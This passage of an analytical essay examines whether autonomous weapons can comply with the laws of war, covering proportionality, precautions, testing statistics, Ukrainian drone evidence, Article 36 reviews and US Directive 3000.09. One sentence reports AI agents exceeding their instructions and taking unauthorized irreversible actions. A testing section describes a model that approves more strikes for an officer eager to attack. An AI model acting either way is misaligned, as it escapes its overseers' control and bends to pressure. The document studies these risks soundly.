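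The value of the same target can change within weeks, even if the number of civilians at risk does not. Schmitt gives the example of an attack on a command centre that would kill five civilians. The attack offers a much greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is already in disarray.

*Losing Humanity* argued that weighing such things takes "more than a balancing of quantitative data", and that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the human judgment involved. Schmitt accepted part of this. He thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust assessments of military advantage, but argued that people could make them in advance. An officer would decide that destroying a tank generally justifies collateral damage up to some level, X, and program that limit into the weapon. X would have to be very conservative, and operators would have to be able to change it as the campaign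 developed. The table in Arkin's governor works in a similar way. Schmitt added that the law requires commanders to be reasonable, not perfect.

Setting a limit on civilian deaths in advance works for short attacks on targets whose value is unlikely to change. If a rocket launcher is shelling a town and the munition needs three minutes to reach it, an officer can judge the attack as well as she could with an ordinary missile. It works less well when she sends many munitions or leaves them in the air for hours. If she allows two civilian deaths per launcher and sends ten munitions, each with one warhead, she has accepted as many as twenty deaths and needs to decide whether that total would be excessive. If the launchers run out of rockets an hour later, the munitions will still apply the limit of two deaths per launcher, even though the launchers are now less valuable targets.

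Designers could make the limit on civilian deaths expire. It might fall to zero after ten minutes unless an officer renewed it, so that a munition that had lost its radio link would no longer make attacks expected to kill civilians based on an old decision. This would prevent some successful attacks, but it fits the purpose of the rule better than a limit that stays valid until the fuel runs out.

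Schmitt would also let the weapon adjust X itself. He suggests that it could accept more harm when it finds a concentration of tanks, and consider whether a tank is heading towards the front or away from it. Letting the weapon lower X is fairly safe for civilians, but letting it raise X means the weapon has to make the judgment that the officer was supposed to have made. Tanks driving away from the front may be fleeing or going round to attack from the side, and the weapon can't tell which from their direction alone.

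One might set X at zero everywhere to avoid the weighing, and many uses of autonomous weapons probably should have this limit. But the rule concerns the harm an attacker *expects*, which includes harm to people the weapon's sensors can't detect, such as a family asleep in a cellar. A weapon that counts only visible civilians will sometimes kill civilians even with X set at zero.

Attackers are not automatically guilty when an estimate turns out wrong. Schmitt says an attacker who reasonably expects five deaths, when five would not be excessive, has not broken the proportionality rule if fifteen people die. That seems fair for a single attack. But if the software repeatedly predicts five deaths and fifteen people die each time, the commander can no longer call its estimates reasonable.

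### Precautions

Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians and to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful. Schmitt criticizes *Losing Humanity* for omitting precautions, and thinks the duty to take them should ease much of the worry about autonomous weapons.

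The duty to take precautions is demanding. If a scout drone could help locate the enemy before a weapon is launched, the army must use it when that is feasible, meaning practically possible given both humanitarian and military needs. It need not do so if the risk to the drone outweighs the benefit of better identification, or if the drone would save more civilians elsewhere. If cutting power lines would disrupt the enemy as much as bombing substations would, with less danger to civilians, the army must attack the lines. Planners make most of these decisions. A munition searching for substations will not attack power lines instead unless somebody has included them among its targets.

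Planners must also compare an autonomous weapon with the alternatives. Schmitt reads the law as forbidding its use if a crewed weapon would do less harm to civilians, be as likely to achieve the objective and put its operators at no significant risk. But the autonomous weapon can be the better choice if it has better sensors or can carry non-lethal arms, and banning it might then leave an army free to use something cruder.

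The duty to cancel an attack is harder for a machine to meet, because the circumstances that require it must "become apparent" to someone. Suppose a munition is in flight toward a radar station at a crossroads when forty refugees arrive there. Software that counts people could easily detect them and steer the munition into a field, perhaps faster than a crew watching another screen. Now suppose instead that the four soldiers operating the radar have deserted, and four villagers are taking it apart for the copper. A person might realize from this that the radar is no longer in use, but software that only counts people would detect the same number as before and continue the attack.

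A designer can avoid some of this by programming the munition to abort whenever the scene differs much from the one its operator approved, without having to interpret the difference. Software can compare every frame of video with the original, and a mistaken abort kills no civilians directly. The villagers might survive because the munition aborted when it detected that the radar's antenna was missing. But the method doesn't work for a munition that finds its own target an hour after launch, because there is no approved scene to compare with.

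Sparrow similarly distinguishes between weapons on a "tight leash" and weapons on a "long leash". His example of a tight leash is a homing torpedo, which may travel for up to forty minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders during that time and the torpedo sinks it anyway, he calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, provided the crew had no reason to expect a surrender when they fired. An underwater drone on a long leash might hunt all military shipping across a wide area for much longer. Nobody has checked whether a particular ship has surrendered, and the drone can't check either.

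One of Sparrow's objections to the long leash concerns the ban on ordering that there be no survivors. An officer may launch the drone hoping it will spare crews who surrender, but knowing it may not recognize them. Sparrow says the objection succeeds only if the ban requires her to protect the opportunity to surrender, rather than just not deny it deliberately. The wording of the ban suggests the narrower duty. Article 57 supports a stronger objection, because it requires constant care whatever she intends.

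The torpedo also shows how much an army can excuse by saying that a precaution wasn't feasible. Nobody can recall a shell once it is fired, and the law doesn't forbid artillery. But an army that removes a munition's radio link to prevent jamming has itself made the attack impossible to cancel. Whether that is lawful depends on what other weapons it could have used. If a recallable weapon would have worked, the army can't defend itself by saying that recall wasn't feasible with the one it chose.

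### Testing a language model's legal judgment

The algorithms Schmitt had in mind in 2013 assign values to sensor readings. Large language models, which learn mainly from text, can do something that looks more like a lawyer's work. Given a page about the two bridges, a model might explain that the second attack depends on the first. A few good answers like this would not be enough to show that machines can now apply proportionality.

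A written exam leaves out much of the difficulty because the question already supplies the relevant facts, such as the presence of a family in a house beside a bridge. A harder and more relevant test would give the model drone video, maps and contradictory radio reports, and measure how often it failed to notice the house.

Scoring the answers is also difficult. Testers can mark a model wrong if it approves an attack on a clearly marked ambulance in ordinary use, but experienced military lawyers may disagree about proportionality. A model that agrees with a lawyer in 80% of cases has done well if two lawyers also agree with each other in 80% of cases, but poorly if they agree in 98%. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because a model that approves every attack scores 95% on a test in which 95 of the 100 attacks are lawful.

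Testers would learn more from pairs of cases that differ in one fact. The model's answer should change if a ceasefire has started in the second version, but not if only the name of the village is different. Testers could also have a neutral officer and one who obviously wants to attack ask the same question. A model that approves more strikes for the second officer would be dangerous in a command post, even if it had done well in the exam.

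### The ship's gun and the patrol robot

A naval gun that shoots down missiles needs very little legal reasoning to comply with all three rules. Far out at sea, hardly anything civilian flies like an attacking missile, and a missile can't surrender. The military advantage is the survival of the ship and its crew, which doesn't need a fresh calculation for each shot, and the expected harm to civilians is usually close to zero. The crew takes most of the precautions, checking for air traffic before switching the gun on.

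Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, note that such systems fire automatically while people monitor them. The Pentagon's 2012 directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships and bases, but not to target people. That restriction avoids the risk of mistaking a farmer with a spade for a combatant, and most of the problem of surrender.

Anderson and Waxman imagine small armed robots that scout ahead of peacekeepers in a town and look for snipers. At first, the robot detects the signature of a weapon and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version, the robot attacks unless the operator stops it. When the enemy learns to jam its link to the operator, designers let the robot act alone.

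In the first version, the machine needs to do little, because a person still applies the rules and a false alarm takes up a few seconds of the operator's attention. In the second, the operator must apply all three rules before the robot fires, and may have very little time. In the last, the robot must apply them itself, and by Schmitt's own standard it is unlawful in itself if it can't tell fighters from civilians.

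The patrol robot's designers might let it fire only at people who are firing at the peacekeepers. That would remove much of the doubt about who is a fighter, and people who are still shooting have not surrendered. But suppose a sniper is firing from the bedroom of a flat while a family lies on the kitchen floor. Anderson and Waxman describe a weapon that recognizes hostile fire but can't take account of nearby civilians, and they expect the United States would not consider it legal to deploy. The patrol robot would be such a weapon unless it could somehow determine that the family was there.

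The robot has one advantage over the peacekeepers because it can stay in the street without anyone dying. It could put down smoke, keep its camera on the window and wait for a person to decide. If the peacekeepers can get behind a wall, they lose a few minutes by waiting. If one of them is lying wounded in the road, somebody has to decide quickly how much danger to the family is acceptable, which the robot's sensors can't determine.

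## Whether built-in constraints can be shown to hold in combat

Suppose engineers correctly code a rule that the patrol robot may not fire into a room where there is a civilian. The robot can still kill the family on the kitchen floor, because its camera can't see below the window. The constraint acts only on what the robot has detected. An army that wants to rely on it has to find out, before sending the robot out, how often what the robot detects differs from what is there.

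### How a weapon can break a correct rule

Software that finishes an attack after jamming cuts the radio link is now fairly standard on small Ukrainian attack drones, though The Kyiv Independent describes it as fairly simple machine vision. Suppose such a drone has a rule that it may strike only what its pilot selected. It is following a lorry when a bus overtakes the lorry, and the two overlap in the camera image for half a second. If the software then follows the bus, the rule won't stop the attack, because the drone's memory now lists the bus as the selected object.

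Software that learns from examples also does worse on things unlike those examples. A model that learned to recognize lorries in summer fields may miss them in snow. It may also assign high certainty to a wrong label for something it has never encountered, and a certainty threshold would not catch that error. Developers often fill gaps in their data with simulations, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop, calls the "reality gap" between simulations and physical systems a major obstacle. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly with vehicles on uneven ground.

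The enemy will try to deceive the sensors as well. Human gunners also fall for decoys, and software may sometimes do better. According to the key points of a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, reproduced in Low (2025), AI can counter decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But a trick that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software, whereas soldiers may not all fall for it. An enemy could even try to make civilians look like a target so that it could blame the other side for a massacre.

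Some constraints depend on a person being able to call off the attack, and they fail when the weapon loses its link to that person. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports that jamming brings down at least half of small piloted drones before they reach the target, so designers have to treat a lost link as normal. If the weapon aborts when it loses the link, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and commanders will ask for a version that carries on. That version may operate without human supervision for a long time. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

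When drones share information, one drone's mistake can spread to the others. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* summarizes a Wall Street Journal account of three drones whose software jointly decided when to strike a Russian position. A rule might require two drones to identify a target before either attacks. But if the second drone's software counts the first drone's report as evidence, both identifications may rest on the same blurred picture. Testers also can't try every combination of states the drones could be in. Ten drones with five possible states each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations.

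Even a well-tested weapon soon changes. According to the CSIS key points, recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield because the enemy keeps changing how it evades them. Retraining can alter numbers throughout a model, so an update that helps it find camouflaged guns may make it worse at recognizing ambulances. The army must then either use the update before anyone has fully tested it or keep using software that the enemy has learned to evade.

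People may also alter or remove the constraint. An enemy could do this to a captured weapon, but the weapon's owner may have a stronger motive. A unit that keeps losing drones because they hold their fire will want to switch the constraint off. Engineers can make this difficult by locking the software and putting the constraint in separate hardware. That would probably stop soldiers in the field, but it would not stop a ministry from ordering the manufacturer to leave the constraint out.

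A learned model may not keep to constraints that it is given as instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions that nobody had authorized. These incidents are evidence of the problem, though they did not involve weapons.

### Verification, validation and proof

Verifying software means checking that it does what its specification says, while validating it means checking that the specification is right for the place where people will use it. Software can pass verification and still fail validation. Engineers could verify that Arkin's prototype rejects every release position from which its bomb would damage a hospital building, and discover only through validation that the blast could still kill the patients.

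Verification can include formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input, not just those that testers tried. Proof works best on the parts of a constraint that depend on a few exactly defined quantities. For example, a munition might be allowed to attack only if less than ten minutes have passed since launch, it is inside the permitted area, and someone has armed it. An engineer describes the control software as a finite set of states with transitions between them. A program called a model checker then searches every state the software can reach for one in which the munition attacks while a condition is false. If there is none, no sequence of inputs can make the modelled software break the rule. The same method can show that a governor's veto always overrides the rest of the weapon.

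Such a proof depends on its assumptions. Suppose the position reported by a munition's navigation system is never wrong by more than *e* metres. If the software permits an attack only when the reported position is more than *e* metres inside the boundary, then the munition must be inside the boundary too. If jamming pushes the error above *e*, the proof no longer guarantees this, so engineers have to test the navigation system as well as prove the software's logic.

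Nobody can prove mathematically that a weapon will never attack a civilian, because nobody can define "civilian" in terms of pixels. For some recognition models, researchers can prove the much weaker claim that sufficiently small changes to a particular photograph will not alter the label. This covers a slightly noisier copy of the photograph, but not a new photograph of the same person from behind. Compliance with the proportionality rule is even harder to prove, since there is no agreed formula for the program to satisfy.

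Engineers don't always do the checks that are possible. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of developers, 56% of the 32 who answered the question had specifically verified and validated their systems' autonomous functions. The least used method was automated model analysis, the survey category closest to model checking, which one of 34 respondents (3%) had used. The sample is too small to represent arms manufacturers, but it gives no reason to assume that they prove everything they could.

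### Why 3,000 trials are not enough

Where proof is impossible, testers have to count failures. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks with probability *p* each time it is used. If the uses are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an army wants to show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. (The law sets no such figure.) It needs enough trials, *n*, that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would complete them all without a failure no more than 5% of the time. This requires 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three, which divides three by the failure rate to get the number of faultless trials needed for 95% confidence. If the weapon fails once, the army needs about 4,740 trials in all. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 faultless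 trials.

A defence ministry can afford to test a $2,000 drone 3,000 times, since the drones would cost $6 million even if none survived. The same number of trials of a million-dollar missile would cost $3 billion, so testers would rely mostly on simulation and face the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real performance.

The more serious difficulty is that the calculation assumes independent trials. Suppose the testers fly 100 missions at each of 30 sites. If the software mistakes a certain kind of farm machinery for a rocket launcher, it may fail again and again at a site with that machinery and never anywhere else. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that the flights are really worth:

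*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of flights at each site and *r* is the correlation between results at the same site. If *r* is 0.1, the 3,000 flights provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones. If none of them fails, the army can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.1%, eleven times the figure it wanted. If every flight at a site always gives the same result, the 3,000 flights provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the failure rate could be over 9% even if none fails.

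Flights in combat are rarely independent, because drones from one unit fly over the same valley in the same weather against the same enemy. A new decoy could make all of them fail on the same morning, even after months without a mistake.

Trials also need to contain the same mix of situations as the fighting. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 trials involve a surrender, and the weapon handles all 15 correctly. By the same calculation as before, it could still attack up to 18% of the people who surrender to it. In ordinary weeks, when surrenders are rare, this hardly affects the overall rate of wrongful attacks. But if the enemy's line collapses and one encounter in ten is a surrender, the weapon could wrongly attack people who are surrendering in up to 1.8% of all encounters.

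A weapon's combat record cannot fully replace trials, because commanders choose when to fly and the record leaves out whatever weather and targets they avoided. A drone that loses its link may send back no video of what it hit. Units have good reason to count the vehicles they destroy, but much less reason to find out whether someone they killed was a civilian. The enemy also studies the weapon and adapts, so an earlier failure rate may no longer hold.

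### Field evidence from Ukraine

The best-known figure from Ukraine comes from the CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which states that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the report, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, 2025). She adds that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be good enough for attacking a trench, but it could endanger civilians if the target were beside a clinic.

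The starting point of 10–20% also looks low. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that new pilots could do as badly as 10%. A drone that hit 80% of the time would be about two or three times as successful as most units, not four or more. The 80% was also that official's prediction in 2024. Later support includes a trade publication's article, DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), which reports an improvement from 20% to 80% in preliminary data from a single brigade using one company's $70 module.

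A commander in Ukraine's National Guard disputed the developers' claims, telling Forbes that his unit had tested the technology a couple of times with "quite inconclusive" results and that the target had to stand out clearly from its background. He had no commercial reason to praise the product, but a couple of tests is a very small sample.

None of these figures measures compliance with the law. If a drone hits 80% of the objects its pilots select, the misses could be strikes on the wrong object or harmless crashes in a field, and the hit rate would be the same.

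Evidence about drones that select their own targets is much scarcer. McAuliffe says in *Lethal algorithms* that reliable numbers are unavailable and that autonomous systems seem to be a small share of the millions of drones both sides have used. She counts Russia's V2U as fully autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, another CSIS publication, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, although the V2U has come closest. The two assessments differ partly because CSIS expects an end-to-end autonomous system to plan its own route and choose how to strike, as well as find the target.

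The best-documented case is a Russian drone that flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that operators had programmed the drone to go to the petrol station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. This account comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators, who belong to one side of the war. They pointed to the drone's lack of antennas and said its onboard computer was unencrypted and contained code that revealed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computers in two other recovered drones. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article,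 as Meduza notes in *NYT* (2026).

If the Ukrainian account is right, better target recognition might not have saved anyone, because the drone crashed before it reached the tanks. The case is weak evidence about legal constraints, though, because the drone may have been doing what its makers intended when it crashed. Local officers say Russia was deliberately aiming at civilian objects.

The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian test is thinner. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relying on the manufacturer's account, reports that ten of the company's quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. People then flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. An inspection like that can't establish whether one of the soldiers was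 already wounded or had his hands up when he was hit.

### American testing capacity

In the United States, the main independent check on new weapons is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who is now an engineering professor, calls it the last hurdle before a technology goes into use, according to t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Within a year the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, partly because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled.

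*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the cuts. Staff at the test office said they each had more programmes now, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times reports that they mentioned gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The office also closed a directorate for emerging technologies, and it oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying weapons. All this suggests that it will be hard to learn how an autonomous drone behaves when it loses its link.

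The GAO found a risk but no defective weapon in the field. People in a shrinking office also have an interest in saying it needs more staff. But their complaint is plausible, and with fewer testers the Pentagon is less likely to find defects that would confirm it.

Outsiders can now check less for themselves. On 30 July 2026 the office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for built-in constraints, since an enemy who knew exactly when a drone holds its fire could exploit that knowledge. But it hardly justifies removing all the reports, because the office can disclose that a weapon failed a test without explaining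 how to make it fail.

The Pentagon also wants to rely more on experience in the field. According to an October 2026 letter quoted by MeriTalk, Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's new programme for autonomous warfare, will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Combat reveals faults that no test range would. But if the Pentagon judges performance by targets destroyed, a drone that often holds its fire when in doubt will lose to one that doesn't.

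### Soldiers are not proved reliable either

Defenders of robots can fairly object that 3,000 trials is a standard of proof no human being has ever met, since no army tests recruits that way before arming them. Testers can also learn things about software that they could never learn about a soldier, because they can run it through the same scene a thousand times, change one detail and run it again. Once they find a fault, they can correct it in every copy.

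There are still good reasons to want more evidence about a machine than about a soldier. Armies have long experience of how soldiers fail, and train and supervise them accordingly, but they have almost no experience of how autonomous weapons fail. Soldiers also differ from one another, so if one mistakes a tripod for a machine gun, another may tell him to stop. A thousand drones with the same software will probably all make that mistake until somebody updates them.

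The fairest comparison would put trained crews and the drone through the same trials, which is roughly what Lucas wanted from his benchmarks. But it would need many trials. Suppose the crews wrongly attack four times in 500 trials and the drone once. The drone's error rate is a quarter of the crews', but if the two were equally reliable, five errors would still split at least that favourably for the drone nearly one time in five.

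### Evidence for a narrow role

An army needs much less evidence if it asks much less of the weapon. Take a munition that attacks only air-defence radars, inside a remote area, for ten minutes after launch. It can wrongly hit civilians only if some are there, so the chance of this on a mission is

P(civilians present) × P(wrongful attack, given that they are present)

If civilians are in the area on fewer than 1 in 50 missions, and the munition wrongly attacks on fewer than 1 in 20 of those missions, then it wrongly attacks on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions overall. By the earlier formula, showing that civilians are rarely present takes about 149 observations of the area with nobody there. Showing that the munition rarely attacks wrongly when they are present takes 59 faultless trials with civilians, or dummies standing in for them, near the radar. The total is 208 observations and trials,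 instead of 2,995 trials. The army can be only about 90% confident in the result, however, because either estimate could be wrong. The observations must also be reasonably independent, so 149 observations of the same valley in one afternoon would not be enough.

Before fielding the munition, the army should also have a proof that the software obeys the limits on time and area, and results from tests of the clock and navigation under jamming. The trials should take place at many sites, with separate results for rare cases such as a radar crew surrendering. A team that did not build the munition should try to deceive it, and any success should count as a failure of the weapon, even if the trick seems unfair. Once the munition is in service, people outside the unit that fires it should examine what it hit.

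The approval should cover one version of the software and one role. After an update to the recognition model, testers would have to repeat the trials with civilians, although the proof about time and area would still hold if that part of the program had not changed. If a commander wants to use the munition in a new role, for an hour near a market town, civilians will be present on nearly every mission, and the 59 faultless trials will show only that it wrongly attacks on fewer than about 1 in 20 of those missions.

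## What governments and commanders must require, and who can hold them to it

An approval that covers one version of a weapon in one role protects civilians only if the army must obtain it and commanders must stay within its limits. International law already requires governments to do some of this. Much of the rest is policy, which a defence ministry can change without anyone else's approval.

### Article 36 weapons review

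Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to any state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This examination is called a weapons review. The article sets out no procedure, but reviewers usually work through much the same steps. For a munition that attacks air-defence radars, they would go roughly like this:

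1. The lawyers establish what they are reviewing, which includes the recognition software and the army's plans for using the munition as well as the warhead.
2. They check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon outright, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers. No treaty bans the munition.
3. They ask whether it would cause fighters unnecessary suffering. It carries an ordinary explosive, so it probably wouldn't.
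4. They ask whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. The answer depends on how often the software mistakes something else for a radar.
5. They consider any other rules that bind the state, and some reviewers also consider the Martens clause.
6. They approve the munition, reject it, or approve it on conditions, such as a ten-minute time limit and no use near towns.

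The reviewers judge the weapon by its normal and expected use. They don't have to predict every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse any rifle.

Step 4 is much harder for autonomous weapons than for bombs. A lawyer can look up a bomb's blast radius in a table. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 briefing for members of Congress, points out that a lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon has to understand how reliably it behaves. This may take technical knowledge or simulations that weapons lawyers have never needed, and without them the lawyer has to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

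Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined, although the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. According to published counts, only about twenty states are known to have a review procedure. Others may review weapons in secret, because the article doesn't require them to publish anything, and no outside body checks whether they conduct reviews.

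Many of the remaining states have no arms industry, but the article covers buying weapons too. A buyer can ask for the seller's review but can't simply adopt the result. The seller may have tested a munition over desert, while the buyer wants to use it over farmland.

Article 36 is also hard to apply to weapons that change after approval. Lawyers generally agree that a major modification calls for a new review, but it is hard to say which software updates count as major. Suppose each update to the radar munition changes the software's answer on a random 1% of test images. Nobody would call one such update a new weapon, but after 30 of them, the software's answer will have changed at least once on about 26% of the images. Reviewers can detect this gradual change by comparing every update with the version they approved, not just with the previous update. A weapon that kept learning in the field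 would be worse, because it could change without an update. The simplest condition for approval is that the weapon must not learn in the field.

### The duty to ensure respect, and the commander's share of it

Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, including those that stayed out of the Protocol. In the first article of each, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Convention in all circumstances. The Conventions protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, among others. A government is hardly ensuring respect for the Conventions if it gives its troops a robot that can't recognize a wounded person and lets them use it where wounded people are likely to be.

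States disagree about whether the duty extends to the conduct of others. The Red Cross thinks each state must do what it reasonably can to stop violations by other states, and the United States rejects this. If the Red Cross is right, a government selling autonomous munitions must find out how the buyer will use them and refuse the sale if the likely use is unlawful. On the narrower reading, the government must at least not encourage violations, as the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States in 1986.

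A commander has to carry out much of this duty. The duty of precautions comes close to requiring her to use a weapon only within its tested limits, though no treaty states that rule. Suppose a navy has tested a munition against warships on the open sea, and she wants to use it where fishing boats are at work. Nobody has measured how often it mistakes a trawler for a patrol boat, so she can't estimate the danger to the crews. If she has another weapon whose behaviour she knows, she should use that.

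The decision is harder if she has no other weapon and the patrol boat is about to fire on a town. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would do with the information available, so the lack of tests counts against the attack but isn't decisive. In either case, she can stay within the weapon's limits only if she knows them. A long test report won't help a captain who has four minutes to decide, so the people who approve a weapon should also give her a short list of the places and targets it is unfit for.

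### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains some of the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons, though Article 36 doesn't bind the United States. The directive, which replaced a 2012 version, requires senior commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval, a duty that the law leaves implicit.

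Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and give trained operators clear ways to switch its functions on and off. Testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

Some weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Applied to a few examples, the rules work out like this:

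| Weapon | Senior approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot selects every target | No | A person selects the targets |
| Supervised naval gun that shoots down missiles | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against drones | No | The same exemption covers deployed uncrewed craft |
| Automatic jammer aimed at drones | No | It applies no lethal or physical force, and only to objects |
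| Munition that searches for any radar of one type | Yes | Software selects the particular radar |
| Patrol robot that fires at snipers on its own | Yes | Software selects people to attack |

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so the 30 small updates might never lead to a new review. It does require testers to check after each change that critical safety features still work.

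The exemptions from senior review depend on what the department *intends* a weapon to do. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can switch from a marked lorry to another may therefore be exempt, if the department intends it to strike only the marked one. The Geneva chair's test, which is based on what a system can do, is safer because a family in the second lorry would be in the same danger whatever the department intended.

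### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment before an attack, when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. The directive can't mean that a person must approve every attack, though it is often read that way, because it also explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved.

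The phrase still rules out some designs, because senior officials must verify before development that the design allows for human judgment in planning and using the weapon, and before fielding they need a demonstration that it does. But the directive doesn't specify how much judgment is enough. A general who picks a valley and lets the weapon operate there for two hours has exercised some, and so has a sergeant who watches each target on a screen for a minute. Defenders of the phrase can rightly say that a ship's gun and a patrol robot need different amounts, but an official who is keen to approve a weapon can call almost any amount appropriate.

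The directive requires some constraints to be built into the machine, such as the limits on an attack's time and area. Users must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive doesn't require the weapon to recognize civilians, the wounded or people who are surrendering. The senior officials check whether the weapon's design and planned use together account for the risk to anyone who isn't a target, so a limit on where commanders may send it can make up for what its software can't do.

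This is close to the reading that applies the compliance requirement to the machine, the operator and the limits of use together, and it has the same weakness, since each part can rely on another that turns out to be missing. The directive also measures these risks against what commanders and operators intend, so the legal review has to identify a commander whose intentions are unlawful.

The directive requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It sensibly adds that this does not mean never engaging targets, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But it gives no figure for an acceptable level, so testers can't tell from it whether they need 300 faultless trials or 30,000.

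### Reviews that nobody outside can see

It isn't clear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by congressional researchers, who knew of no weapon that had gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners about individual weapons, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports a similar refusal that September. Perhaps the exemptions cover nearly everything the department wants and the review hardly matters, or perhaps the department conducts reviews in secret and they may matter a great deal, but an outsider can't tell which.

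Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version of the directive made the process clearer without imposing major new limits on development. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, warns that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. It probably does, since manufacturers are more willing to spend money when they know what officials will ask for. This is a fault only if officials approve every proposal, and the department doesn't disclose how often they refuse one.

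### Changes in American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished its report. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' advances may require American forces "to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

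A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That could be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future. The doctrine doesn't approve any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still applies. But most people can't read the current doctrine, because the only public edition dates from 2018.

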